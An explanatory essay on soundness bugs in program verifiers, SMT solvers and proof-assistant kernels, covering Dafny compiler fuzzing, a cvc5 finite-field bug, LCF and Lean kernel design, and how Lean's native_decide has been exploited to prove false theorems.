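Later work has mostly looked for other kinds of bug. In *Crash-free Deductive Verifiers*, Nauta, Gerhold and Huisman (2026) built a fuzzer for VerCors, a verifier for concurrent programs. It found several inputs that made VerCors crash, including an empty list of named constants. In C++ programs, names containing only the letters u and l caused a parse error. The researchers also found three bugs in another verifier, VeriFast, two of them new, but none in Dafny, perhaps because others had already tested it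 so heavily. They say they were not looking for unsoundness.

One review of earlier fuzzers for program verifiers covers three tools, all of which test Dafny. Tests of Dafny's verifier also exercise Boogie and Z3, since every query passes through them. Verus shares only Z3 with Dafny, so a short list of known soundness bugs in Verus would be weak evidence that it has few.

A precision bug can also be a clue to a soundness bug. Donaldson (2026) describes Equifuzz, a fuzzer for commercial tools that check whether two hardware designs are equivalent. It generates complicated designs that are known to be equivalent to trivial ones. When a tool wrongly reports a difference, its counterexample often contains the wrong value that the tool computed. The researchers then used the tool to try to prove that the design produces this value, and in some cases the tool proved the false claim. This method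 works only if the tool has derived something false. Dafny's failure to prove that [1] is not a prefix of [2], one of the precision bugs XDsmith found, may have come from a missing fact, in which case there would be no false result to try to prove.

### Why a miscompilation undoes a correct proof

Dafny's verifier proves properties of Dafny source code, but people run the C#, Java or Python that the compiler produces from it. *Randomised Testing of the Compiler for a Verification-Aware Programming Language* (Donaldson, Sheth et al., 2024) presents two fuzzers for the compiler, fuzz-d and DafnyFuzz, which cover more of the language than XDsmith, including loops. They found 24 new bugs, of which Dafny's developers had confirmed 18 and fixed 9 by publication.

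The researchers classed nine of the 24 bugs as soundness issues, meaning that the compiled program ran but behaved differently from its source, either by computing a wrong result or by stopping with an unexpected error. Dafny's developers had given five of them that label, and the researchers judged that the other four also qualified. All nine were in the compiler, and none let the verifier accept a false statement. The remaining bugs made Dafny crash or produce code that the next compiler rejected, so they were hard to miss.

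One of the nine needs only a few lines to reproduce, shown here in shortened form:

```
var a := new int[] [1, 2];
var n := |{a}|;
assert n == 1;
print n;
```

The expression `{a}` is a set whose only element is the array a, and the bars give the set's size. The assertion is true, and a proof of it would be correct, but the Java version of the program printed 2. Compilation removes assertions, so nothing compares n with 1 while the program runs. If a later line read element n − 1 of a one-element list, the verifier could prove the read safe because n − 1 is 0. In the Java program, n − 1 would be 1, and the read would go past the end of the list.

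When a compiler silently miscompiles verified code, the proof does not apply to the program that people run. Reading the source code does not reveal the error, because the source code is correct. Donaldson and colleagues therefore consider silent miscompilation arguably worse than a bug in the verifier, and at the time saw extensive testing as the only practical defence.

The usual way to find such bugs is to compile one program into several languages and compare the outputs. XDsmith found a program about multisets (sets that can contain an element more than once) for which Java gave the right answer while C#, Go and JavaScript gave three different wrong ones. Comparison misses a bug that makes every version wrong in the same way. Dafny once compiled "is a superset of" as "is a subset of" for every language, and XDsmith caught this only because the verifier's result did not match the compiled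 program's behavior. To catch bugs shared by every version, fuzz-d includes a separate interpreter for Dafny, and DafnyFuzz computes the expected result as it generates each program.

Testing still misses a lot. In eight-hour runs, fuzz-d exercised about 46% of the lines in Dafny's code and XDsmith about 33%, compared with 74% for the developers' own test suite. Boonriong and colleagues later ran fuzz-d automatically on proposed changes to Dafny and found three new bugs, including another miscompilation into Java. They also ran it ten times on each of the changes that had introduced 20 known compiler bugs, leaving out miscompilations because duplicates are hard to recognise. It found four of the bugs every time, two at least half the time, and the other 14 never. Some of those 14 needed recursion, which fuzz-d doesn't generate.

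### Solver bugs

Sun, Yang and Zhou (2025), in *Once4All*, used a language model to help find bugs in Z3 and cvc5. They gave GPT-4 the documentation for each theory the solvers support, such as strings or sets, and had it write a grammar and then a Python program that produces random formulas in that theory. When the solvers could not parse the output, GPT-4 received the error messages and corrected the program. The fuzzer then ran without the model. It cut pieces out of old formulas that had triggered solver bugs and filled the gaps with newly generated ones.

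The fuzzer then compared the solvers' results. If one solver returns "satisfiable" and the other "unsatisfiable", the first can also output values that should satisfy the formula. If they do, the second solver is wrong. For features that only one solver has, the fuzzer compared different versions of that solver, which cannot reveal a mistake that all the versions share.

Sun and colleagues reported 45 bugs, and the developers confirmed 43 and fixed 40.

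| Type of bug | Z3 | cvc5 | Likely effect on a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 20 | 15 | No answer, so the proof fails |
| Invalid model | 4 | 2 | The proof fails, with a misleading counterexample |
| Soundness | 3 | 1 | May accept an incorrect program |

Only four of the 45 bugs were therefore wrong verdicts, and even those may not all be dangerous. Sun and colleagues count any disagreement between "satisfiable" and "unsatisfiable" as a soundness bug, but only a wrong "unsatisfiable" can make a verifier accept an incorrect program. The published totals do not separate the two kinds of error. Most of the bugs affected only development versions, but three in Z3 had existed for more than six years.

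One of cvc5's invalid-model bugs was in its theory of finite fields, where arithmetic wraps around at a prime number. A different bug in the same theory made cvc5 wrongly return "unsatisfiable". The company TBTL found this second bug while testing NAVe, its verifier for zero-knowledge programs, which let someone prove that a computation was done correctly without revealing its private data. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* traces the bug to a few lines of code.

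The solver has a special method for sums of the form

```
bitsum(b0, b1, ..., b(n−1))  =  b0 + 2·b1 + 4·b2 + ... + 2^(n−1)·b(n−1)
```

If every b is 0 or 1, the sum is at most 2ⁿ − 1, so the solver can answer "unsatisfiable" when the sum must equal a constant C that is 2ⁿ or more. But the definition of `bitsum` doesn't restrict the b's to 0 or 1. That requires separate constraints, and the solver did not check for them before comparing C with 2ⁿ. The right check appeared a few lines later in the code, where it guarded a different step.

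TBTL reduced the failure to a single equation over a field with a 77-digit prime:

```
2·w0 + w1 = 4
```

The formula has the solution w0 = 2, w1 = 0, but the solver rewrote the left side as bitsum(w1, w0), a sum with n = 2 terms, and returned "unsatisfiable" because 4 ≥ 2². The formula doesn't involve bits, so a user could run into the bug without having used `bitsum`.

NAVe, like Dafny, accepts a program when the solver returns "unsatisfiable", so a single equation like this in the query could make a flawed program pass. The open-source version of Picus, another verifier for zero-knowledge circuits, also uses this solver. The fix moved six lines so that the comparison runs only after the solver has checked that every term is a bit, and cvc5's developers merged it on 27 February 2026.

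Dafny sends its queries to Z3 by default, so this bug does not affect ordinary Dafny proofs. But it shows a limit of cross-checking with a second solver, because fewer solvers support newer theories. Many solvers handle integer arithmetic, while cvc5 was one of the first general-purpose solvers to support finite fields directly.

### What the counts cannot show

A bug count depends partly on how hard people have looked, and none of these numbers is a failure rate for verified programs. Donaldson points out that a fuzzer's success depends as much on how reliable its target is, including any hardening from earlier fuzzing, as on how good the fuzzer is. Dafny has the longest public record here in part because researchers and Amazon have spent years testing it.

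The inputs also differ from the formulas that real programs produce. Once4All ran about ten million formulas and found 727 that triggered a bug, or roughly one in 14,000. This rate is a poor estimate of how often a solver fails in ordinary use, because the formulas started from examples that had broken solvers before, and 35 of the 45 bugs that the team reported were crashes. Solvers could fail far less often on the formulas that Dafny generates for working code, but they could also fail in ways that the fuzzer never tried.

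A soundness bug makes a proof worthless as evidence only if the proof relied on the bug, and even then the program may still be correct. Dafny 4.5.0, for example, added missing checks on type parameters, such as whether a type's values may refer to the heap, and the developers warned that some existing programs would stop building until users added annotations. Some users' code had evidently got past the old checks, or the developers thought it likely. That code was not necessarily wrong, since in many cases the missing annotation may have been true.

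A better way to measure the danger of soundness bugs would be to rerun a large collection of verified projects after each fix, count the proofs that stop passing, and look for real errors in the code behind them. XDsmith, fuzz-d, DafnyFuzz and Once4All used generated inputs instead. Donaldson, who has spent years finding bugs in such tools, is "not fully sold" on how dangerous these bugs are. The published counts are compatible with his doubt, but also with a few bad proofs that nobody has noticed.

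## How a small kernel checks a proof

A proof assistant accepts a theorem only after its kernel has checked every logical step, whichever program proposed them. LCF-style provers such as HOL Light and Isabelle enforce this through their programming language. In Lean and Rocq, the kernel checks a finished proof, much as a compiler checks the types in a program.

### Theorems as a protected type

In an LCF-style prover, a theorem is a value of a type usually called `thm`. Any part of the prover can store or print such values, but only the kernel's functions can create them, and each function applies one inference rule. The language's type checker rejects any other code that tries to build a `thm` directly.

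A simplified kernel could provide the six functions below. "Γ ⊢ A" means that A follows from the list of assumptions Γ.

| Rule | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | a formula A | A ⊢ A |
| ∧-introduction | Γ ⊢ A and Δ ⊢ B | Γ, Δ ⊢ A ∧ B |
| ⇒-introduction | Γ, A ⊢ B | Γ ⊢ A ⇒ B |
| ⇒-elimination | Γ ⊢ A ⇒ B and Δ ⊢ A | Γ, Δ ⊢ B |
| ∀-introduction | Γ ⊢ A, where Γ does not mention x | Γ ⊢ ∀x. A |
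| ∀-elimination | Γ ⊢ ∀x. A and a value t | Γ ⊢ A with t in place of x |

These rules are enough to prove the verification condition of `Max`, given two facts that a library would already contain. One is that x ≥ x for all x, and the other is that x < y implies y ≥ x for all x and y.

```
 1.  a ≥ b  ⊢  a ≥ b                         assumption
 2.         ⊢  a ≥ a                         library fact, x = a
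 3.  a ≥ b  ⊢  a ≥ a ∧ a ≥ b                 ∧-introduction, 2 and 1
 4.         ⊢  a ≥ b ⇒ a ≥ a ∧ a ≥ b         ⇒-introduction, 3
 5.  a < b  ⊢  a < b                         assumption
 6.         ⊢  a < b ⇒ b ≥ a                 library fact, x = a, y = b
 7.  a < b  ⊢  b ≥ a                         ⇒-elimination, 6 and 5
 8.         ⊢  b ≥ b                         library fact, x = b
 9.  a < b  ⊢  b ≥ a ∧ b ≥ b                 ∧-introduction, 7 and 8
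10.         ⊢  a < b ⇒ b ≥ a ∧ b ≥ b         ⇒-introduction, 9
11.         ⊢  (line 4) ∧ (line 10)          ∧-introduction, 4 and 10
12.         ⊢  ∀a. ∀b. (line 11)             ∀-introduction, twice
```

Line 12 is allowed because line 11 has no assumptions left. If the kernel did not check this, it would allow the step from x = 0 ⊢ x = 0 to x = 0 ⊢ ∀x. x = 0. Three more steps would give "if 0 = 0, then every number is 0".

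Putting t in place of x is also easy to get wrong. The formula ∀x. ∃y. y > x means that for every integer x there is a larger integer y. Replacing x with a variable named y must not give ∃y. y > y, which is false. Peano Lab avoids such clashes by storing each variable as a number, found by counting outwards to the quantifier it belongs to, but its code still has to adjust those numbers whenever it moves a formula under another quantifier.

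Once the kernel of an LCF-style prover has produced line 12 of a proof, the prover can discard the first eleven lines. Paulson quotes Mike Gordon, who worked on LCF, comparing this to a lecturer who wipes a small blackboard to make room for the rest of the proof.

### Proofs as data

Lean and Rocq keep the whole proof, in a form that comes from programming. A statement is a type, and a proof of it is a value of that type. A proof of A ∧ B is a pair of proofs. A proof of A ⇒ B is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, and a proof of ∀x. A is a function that takes any x and returns a proof of A for that x. In Lean, the same result looks like this:

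```
theorem max_vc (a b : Int) :
    (a ≥ b → a ≥ a ∧ a ≥ b) ∧ (a < b → b ≥ a ∧ b ≥ b) :=
  ⟨fun h => ⟨Int.le_refl a, h⟩,
   fun h => ⟨Int.le_of_lt h, Int.le_refl b⟩⟩
```

The text after `:=` is the proof term. Angle brackets make pairs, and `fun h =>` starts a function with argument h. The first function takes a proof h of a ≥ b and returns a proof of a ≥ a paired with h. The second takes a proof of a < b, which the library lemma `Int.le_of_lt` turns into a proof of a ≤ b. Each `fun` corresponds to ⇒-introduction, and each pair to ∧-introduction.

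The kernel works out the type of the term from the term's parts and compares it with the type the author stated. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who write their own checkers, identifies this comparison as the step that decides whether a proof is correct. The two types can be written differently and still match. For example, `Int.le_refl a` proves a ≤ a, while the theorem states a ≥ a. Lean defines x ≥ y as y ≤ x, so the kernel has to unfold that definition before the types match.

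Lean can also export the term to a file for another program to check. One such program is nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust.

### Why a faulty tactic cannot prove a false theorem

People rarely write out such steps themselves. Instead, they call tactics, which are programs that search for a proof. Suppose a tactic has a sign error and concludes b ≥ a from a ≥ b. When someone runs it on the `Max` that returns the smaller number, it needs the theorem a ≥ b ⊢ b ≥ a. In HOL Light, the tactic can only get a theorem from the kernel's functions, and no sequence of calls returns this one. In Lean, the tactic can write down any term, but the kernel rejects it because its type doesn't match. Either way, the user sees an error or waits for a search that never finishes.

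In the proof-search library Aesop, the developers used a data type that Lean's logic forbids, so they had to mark it as unsafe. *Type Checking in Lean 4* points out that users can still rely on the proofs Aesop finds, because the kernel checks the resulting terms regardless of how Aesop found them.

A faulty tactic can still produce a valid proof of the wrong theorem, for instance by replacing the goal with an easier one. Peano Lab therefore keeps its own copy of the original formula and checks the finished proof against it. Its tests include a forged proof state for 0 = 1 with no goals left to prove.

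The LCF design also depends on its programming language. Peano Lab is written in Python, where a programmer can define an object that compares equal to any formula. Its checker has to guard against such objects explicitly, while a strict type system would prevent some of these tricks automatically.

### What the kernels contain

HOL Light and Isabelle use higher-order logic, which has simple types and terms built from variables, constants and functions. *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) shows that HOL Light defines its types, terms and theorems in seven lines of code. *Isabelle's Metalogic* (Nipkow and Roßkopf, 2021) presents Isabelle's underlying logic with nine inference rules and a short list of axioms about equality. Two of the rules handle function application, and one handles Isabelle's type classes.

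The kernels of Lean and Rocq have more to check because both systems use dependent type theory, in which a type can mention a value, as in "lists of length n".

A type of all types that contained itself would lead to a contradiction, so Lean and Rocq arrange types in an endless series of levels called universes. Lean numbers the levels, while Rocq writes them all as `Type`. Rocq's kernel collects constraints on which levels must be below others, then checks that the constraints can all hold together.

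Users also define inductive types by listing how to construct their values. For example, a natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number. The kernel must reject some definitions because they would allow a proof of False. Suppose the only constructor of a type T takes a function from T to False. Any value of T would then contain such a function, and applying the function to that value would prove False. This argument is itself a function from T to False, so the constructor can use it to make a value of T, and applying the function to that value proves False.

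Recursive functions need a termination check because they can serve as proofs. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022), a study of a C compiler verified in Rocq, gives this example:

```
Fixpoint loop {A: Type} (n : nat) {struct n}: A := loop n.
```

The function is declared to return a value of any type A, including False, but it only calls itself forever. Rocq's kernel normally rejects it because n never gets smaller, but an option can turn off this termination check. The study identifies the termination and universe checks as particular sources of critical bugs in the kernel. Lean's kernel instead generates a recursor for each inductive type, which is a function that captures the allowed form of recursion. Lean's front end must translate recursive definitions into terms the kernel accepts.

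Finally, the kernel has to decide when two types are equal after computation, as it did with ≥ and ≤. For example, it can check a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 by calculating both sides. In *Don't trust, verify*, Broekhoff (2025) explains that no algorithm can decide this equality in every case for Lean's theory, so Lean's kernel uses an approximation. Broekhoff constructs types α, β and γ for which the algorithm accepts α = β and β = γ but not α = γ. This makes the kernel reject some valid terms, but doesn't by itself make it accept invalid ones. In a December post, theHigherGeometer (2026) tentatively reports that Lean's latest development build has an algorithm without this defect.

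Developers add features to the kernel for speed. Carneiro describes in *Lean4Lean* (2024) how Lean 4's kernel gained fast arithmetic on large numbers, nested inductive types and built-in access to the fields of a structure. Nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel throughout Lean 3's release history, but the new features in Lean 4 introduced some.

Published line counts reflect these differences, though they do not all measure the same thing.

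| Prover or checker | Lines | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| HOL Light | about 400 | All kernel functions, in 2014 |
| Isabelle | about 2,500 | The theorem type only, in 2021 |
| Rocq | about 20,000 of OCaml and 10,000 of C | The kernel, including a virtual machine for computation, in 2021 |
| Lean | about 5,000 or about 20,000 | The kernel, in two conflicting estimates |
| nanoda and lean4lean | about 6,000–8,000 each | Complete checkers for Lean, including code that prints results |

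The Rocq figures come from *Touring the MetaCoq Project* (2021). For Lean, *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) gives 5,000 lines of C++ without explaining the count. The mathematician Floris van Doorn gave the estimate of 20,000 in an online discussion, *Trusted codebase size* (Dvořák and van Doorn, 2025). Van Doorn was unsure of the number and noted that Lean's developers had not tried to make the kernel as small as possible. The same discussion is the source for the two independent checkers. *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics* counts more than 1,000 lines in the core of a Rust checker for Lean, apparently nanoda, and more than 5,000 with imported modules.

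Isabelle's figure is a minimum. Nipkow and Roßkopf write that its kernel has no clear boundary and is at least ten times longer than their 300-line definition of the logic. Isabelle's developers optimized the kernel for speed, and its multithreading has caused a soundness problem.

A kernel is not necessarily small. Rocq's kernel is about as long as Boogie, although Dafny depends on its own translator and Z3 as well as Boogie. HOL Light's kernel could fit in a short chapter of a textbook.

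### Paulson's argument for smaller kernels

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that exploited a kernel bug and got past an outdated version of the nanoda checker. Prompted by this, Paulson (2026) argued in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that dependent type theories put too much in their kernels.

Paulson, who created Isabelle, would rather assume very little and derive the rest. The even numbers are a simple example. A set of numbers is called closed here if it contains 0 and contains n + 2 whenever it contains n. In higher-order logic, the user can define the even numbers as the numbers that belong to every closed set. It follows that 0 is even, that n + 2 is even if n is, and that a property holds for all even numbers if the set of numbers with that property is closed. This last fact is the induction principle, which the user has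 proved from more basic rules. Isabelle derives recursive data types and recursive functions by more elaborate versions of this method.

Paulson compares deriving inductive types from the kernel's basic rules to breaking rocks. But a mistake in code outside the kernel can only make a definition fail, since every step goes through those rules. If inductive types are built into the kernel, a mistake in handling them can produce a proof of False. The Collatz bug involved nested inductive types, and Paulson attributes several Rocq bugs to pattern matching with recursive functions. He says he doesn't know exactly why dependent type theories cannot derive these features too.

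Paulson also criticizes stored proofs. An LCF-style prover doesn't need them, they use a lot of memory, and he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that had passed a prover's own kernel. He concludes that anyone who cares mainly about soundness should use HOL Light or HOL4, a related prover, and concedes that Isabelle has had more bugs than either.

Two days later, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, published a defence of proof terms that did not mention Paulson. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), he classes the fault as a programming error, not a hole in Lean's theory. Getting past both checkers had required two unrelated bugs, and nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs. A further AI search found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. This at least partly answers Paulson's remark about independent checkers,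 although these were errors people had gone looking for, not false theorems anyone had relied on.

De Moura also values stored proofs because the kernel can check them in a separate process. Kumar's proof had used programming features to send a bad definition straight to the kernel, and some people suggested restricting those features. De Moura replied that an attacker could alter Lean's compiled files or memory anyway, so the kernel must be able to reject bad input while running in its own process.

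Other users of dependent type theory defend the larger kernel because they want to compute inside proofs. Their functions are programs that the kernel can run, while HOL Light has to justify each step of a calculation with basic rules. This is convenient, but a prover can produce a working program without it. Nipkow and Roßkopf, for example, wrote a proof checker in Isabelle and had Isabelle translate it automatically into a programming language.

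Their checker also shows that Paulson's two complaints are separate. Isabelle can optionally record proof terms, and those that Nipkow and Roßkopf check have only eight kinds of step. Storing proofs therefore doesn't require a large kernel. Lean's and Rocq's kernels are large because of the logic they implement. Paulson's complaint about computing resources is stronger. Checking about 12% of Isabelle's main library took 26 minutes, though the researchers had not optimized their checker. Lean's creator acknowledges in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) that the current way of rechecking exported proofs does not scale to Lean's largest projects, one of which has over 50 million lines.

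Lean's developers have since moved somewhat towards Paulson's position. They are simplifying the kernel's logic, and Breitner (2026) says in *Riemann con leche* that this makes new checkers easier to write.

### What a kernel leaves uncovered

A kernel checks that a theorem follows from the axioms, but an author can add axioms. Lean has three official ones, and a checker can refuse proofs that use any others. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) shows how much someone has to believe to accept Lean's logic by comparing it with ZFC, the usual set theory behind mathematics, plus infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, which are infinities too large for ZFC to prove they exist. Earlier work showed that Lean's theory is free of contradiction exactly when this set theory is. The paper proves that the two also agree on every statement of second-order arithmetic, which covers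 whole numbers and sets of them. The theorem about `Max` is such a statement, so a person who trusts that set theory has no further reason to doubt Lean's axioms here.

The kernel also works on internal data, while people read text on a screen. A file could define a relation that holds between any two integers, give it a symbol that looks just like ≥, and use it to prove that the wrong `Max` is correct. Every step of the proof would be valid. The computer scientist Freek Wiedijk called this problem Pollack-inconsistency, after Pollack, who asked which theorem a machine has checked.

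*Type Checking in Lean 4* warns that a minimal checker offers no protection against lookalike symbols, or against an altered definition hidden where no reviewer will look. Exporting the proof to an independent checker helps a little. That checker can print the theorem it received, so the export program need not be correct, but the reader then has to trust the checker's printing code. Nipkow and Roßkopf write that Isabelle users cannot inspect the internal form of a theorem and so have to trust the front end. They suggest adding a layer that displays this form readably, and mention HOL Zero, a prover designed to avoid misleading output.

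As with Dafny, there is also a gap between the verified source code and the software that runs. Lean's compiler translates the code into C, a C compiler produces the executable, and Lean's runtime manages its memory and files.

An experiment in April 2026 tested this gap. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a Lean version of the compression library zlib, and proved theorems about it. One of the main theorems covers any data smaller than a gigabyte (1,024³ bytes):

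```
decompress (compress data) = data
```

This theorem is useful, but a pair of functions that left the data unchanged would also satisfy it, and it does not cover malicious files that `compress` would never produce. Lean-zip has other theorems about its compression format, but none about the module that reads ZIP archives.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how the experimenter removed the theorems and documentation from lean-zip, so that they would not influence the result, and had a Claude agent attack the code. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, completing roughly 105 million executions. It found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it did find two bugs in code the proofs did not cover.

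One was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, in the function that reserves memory for arrays of bytes. For an array of n bytes, the function reserves n + 24 bytes, using the extra 24 for bookkeeping. But the sum is a 64-bit number, which wraps around to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the function reserves only 23 bytes, and the program can then write file contents past the end of them. A 156-byte ZIP file was enough to trigger the overflow. When the essay appeared, the fault affected every version of Lean 4, and a fix was awaiting approval.

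The other bug was a denial of service in the unverified archive module. The module read a file's stated size from the archive and tried to reserve that much memory without checking it against the archive's real size. A tiny archive with a stated file size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

The essay then states that every Lean proof assumes a correct runtime. This is too broad, since nanoda can check an exported proof without Lean's runtime, but it is a fair warning to people who rely on the result shown in their editor. In September 2026, *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) showed Lean 4.33.1 marking a tiny, meaningless proof of that theorem as correct. The cause was a fault in Lean's low-level function for extracting substrings, not a soundness bug in the kernel.

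## Proof by computation and native evaluation

Some proofs are mostly calculation. To prove from the definition that 223 is prime, one can show that none of the numbers from 2 to 222 divides it, which takes 221 small proofs. For a ten-digit number, such a proof would be far too long. Computational reflection avoids this by replacing the small proofs with the result of a program.

The author first writes a decision procedure, a program that answers yes or no, in the prover's own language. The author then proves once that a "yes" is always right. After that, each new theorem needs only a run of the program. Here is a sketch in Lean:

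```
def isPrime (n : Nat) : Bool :=
  2 ≤ n && (List.range n).all (fun d => d < 2 || n % d != 0)

theorem isPrime_sound (n : Nat) (h : isPrime n = true) : Nat.Prime n := ...

theorem prime_223 : Nat.Prime 223 := isPrime_sound 223 rfl
```

The program checks that n is at least 2 and that dividing n by each d from 2 to n − 1 leaves a remainder. The dots stand for an ordinary proof. In the last line, `rfl` is Lean's proof that a term equals itself. It has to prove `isPrime 223 = true`, so the kernel computes `isPrime 223` and compares the result with `true`, just as it unfolded ≥ to match ≤ in the theorem about `Max`. The proof term is just as short for larger numbers, but takes longer to check.

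Nobody has to trust `isPrime` itself, because the author couldn't prove `isPrime_sound` if the program skipped a divisor. But something has to evaluate `isPrime 223`, and that evaluation can add a lot to the trusted base or nothing.

### Ways to run the program

The table lists the main options, roughly in order of how much they add.

| Method | How the prover gets the value | Added to the trusted base |
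|---|---|---|
| Isabelle's simplifier (`code_simp`) | Rewrites the term step by step, using the kernel's rules | Nothing |
| Lean's `decide` | The kernel reduces the term | Nothing |
| Rocq's `vm_compute` | A virtual machine in the kernel runs bytecode | The bytecode compiler and virtual machine |
| Rocq's `native_compute` | Rocq translates the term to OCaml, compiles it and runs it | The translation and the OCaml compiler |
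| Isabelle's `eval` | Isabelle generates a program in the language ML and runs it | The code generator, its settings and the ML compiler |
| Lean's `decide +native`, also called `native_decide` | Lean compiles the program and runs it | Lean's compiler and runtime, and any replacement code |

Lean's `decide` automates the pattern above for statements that have a decision procedure. It normally does the calculation twice, once outside the kernel and once inside. The `+kernel` option skips the outside run. This option adds nothing to the trusted base, because the kernel does the calculation either way.

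Trusting all of Rocq's kernel includes trusting `vm_compute`, though Rocq could check proofs more slowly without it. The last three rows cover native evaluation, in which the prover runs compiled code and accepts the answer without checking each step.

People accept that risk for speed. Mr Proof (2025), in *Way to turn off integer optimisations?*, asked Lean's users which parts of the system rely on unverified optimizations. One of them, Robin Arnez, explained that compiled Lean code can read any array element in fixed time, while the time the kernel needs grows with the length of the array. If the kernel takes i steps to reach element i, reading every element of a 100,000-element array once takes about five billion steps, compared with 100,000 in compiled code.

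The kernel sometimes cannot finish evaluating a function that needs a separate proof that its recursion ends, because it may have to evaluate that proof too. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that `decide` might not work on such functions. In *Proofs by computation*, Mitra (2025) asked for a tactic that would run compiled code but still build a proof as it went.

Carneiro (2025) questioned how often native evaluation is needed, writing in *ofReduceBool and all that* that "you can get pretty far with kernel computation if you use it right." Henrik Böving replied that kernel computation would not work for `bv_decide`, a tactic for fixed-width integers, because its hash tables can hold hundreds of thousands of entries.

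### One term with two values

Native evaluation is sound only if the compiled program always gives the same value as the logical definition. Suppose a bug in the compiled remainder operation made `isPrime` miss both divisors of 221 (13 × 17). Native evaluation would then establish `isPrime 221 = true`, while the kernel, following the definition, would establish `isPrime 221 = false`. Together these give `true = false`, which is a proof of False, and any statement can be proved from False, including statements unrelated to primes.

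A compiler bug can cause such a disagreement, but in Lean a replacement implementation is a more likely cause. A definition that is convenient for proofs is often slow to run, so Lean lets programmers attach faster code to it. The attribute `implemented_by` tells the compiler to use another Lean function, and `extern` tells it to use a function written in a language such as C. Neither requires a proof that the two versions agree, though a third attribute, `csimp`, normally does.

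cmlsharp (2025), in *Array.foldl bug (can prove False with native_decide)*, reported a disagreement in a standard function that combines the elements of an array. If the caller asked for a range that ran past the end of the array, the logical definition stopped at the last element. The fast version ignored all the elements and returned the starting value. That is an everyday programming mistake, and in most languages it would only be a nuisance. Here it was enough to prove False.

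Meiburg (2025), in *idea*, wrote that some mathematicians, including, as far as Meiburg knew, Kevin Buzzard and Terence Tao, refuse proofs that use `native_decide`. Meiburg understood that they object less to the size of the extra trusted code than to `implemented_by`, because anyone can attach it to anything. Meiburg proposed a version of `native_decide` that ignores `implemented_by`. This would leave the compiler and runtime in the trusted base but remove the part that any author can extend.

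### The string-slicing case

The false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Ilunga published at the security company Trail of Bits exploited a disagreement between the logical definition of Lean's substring function and its compiled version. Given a one-byte slice at an extremely large position, the logical definition returns the empty string, since there is no text there, but the compiled function returned the whole original string.

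The proof evaluated the same string slice twice. Ordinary evaluation showed that it was empty, but `native_decide` showed that it contained text. An empty string therefore equalled a non-empty one, and Fermat's Last Theorem followed from the contradiction.

The editor's blue check marks were accurate, but they mean only that the kernel has accepted a proof from the axioms declared in the file and its imports. In this case native evaluation had added a false axiom, and the kernel correctly checked a proof that relied on it. Lean's `#print axioms` command showed the addition by listing the three standard axioms and a fourth, whose name ended in `_native.native_decide.ax_1_1`. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model-written proof of the same theorem uses only the standard three.

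The Trail of Bits team found the fault while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new method of code review. There turned out to be a second fault: with huge positions, the compiled function could read memory that the program had already released. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory error about three hours after the report and fixed the remaining disagreement between the definition and the compiled code five days after the report. Version 4.34.0 contains both fixes. Its first release candidate appeared on 10 August 2026 and the final version on 14 September.

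This case is fairly strong evidence against treating native evaluation as a proof. The bug was in a basic library function in every stable version up to 4.33.1, and nobody had to attach a deliberately incorrect replacement to exploit it.

### Fast arithmetic inside the kernel

Kernels also rely on special code for whole-number arithmetic, which creates a smaller risk of the same kind. Lean's logic defines operations on natural numbers, such as addition, by recursion, one step at a time. Calculating 223 % 17 that way is slow, and multiplying two 100-digit numbers is infeasible. Lean's kernel therefore stores numbers in binary and uses special code for 15 operations, including multiplication, remainders and comparisons. That code usually relies on GMP, a widely used C library for large numbers. The special code computes every remainder in `isPrime`, even with plain `decide`.

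If GMP returned a wrong product, that product would again have two values, one from the library and one from the definition. But the list of accelerated operations is short and fixed, and users cannot add their own code to it. Other checkers can also repeat the computation with different software. According to Böving in Mr Proof's thread, nanoda uses a library written entirely in Rust, so it would probably catch a proof that exploited a GMP bug. The checker lean4lean is less helpful because it used the same arithmetic code as Lean at the time.

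Using the operations adds nothing to the axiom list. Violeta Hernández asked in the same thread whether "GMP is correct" was in effect an axiom of Lean, and it more or less is for anyone who uses only the official kernel.

In September 2025 Arnez wrote that Lean's users were "pretty sure" they could trust GMP, the arithmetic library Lean uses. A year later Lean began to require GMP 6.3.0 or newer because bugs in older versions could, in rare cases, make Lean produce unsound results, as the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) explains. The portable Linux releases had used version 6.1.2 until then. Lean 4.34.0 also limits each number in the kernel to 128 megabytes by default, partly to keep calculations within the range where people have used GMP heavily. The limit still allows numbers with more than 300 million decimal digits.

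Verifying the kernel's own code does not remove this dependency. De Moura expects that if a kernel with a consistency proof is still unsound, the cause is most likely in Lean's compiler or runtime, and he counts the large-number library as part of the runtime.

### How Lean records native evaluation

Lean did not at first reliably record when a proof used native evaluation. Carneiro (2023), in *soundness bug*, showed that a proof could use compiled code without any axiom for it appearing in the list of axioms the proof depended on. The kernel could call the compiler to evaluate a term and treated the result as an ordinary calculation. If the compiled program read random bytes, the kernel could get different results on different runs, which made it possible to derive a contradiction. Carneiro suggested making the evaluation step an axiom so that it would appear in the list.

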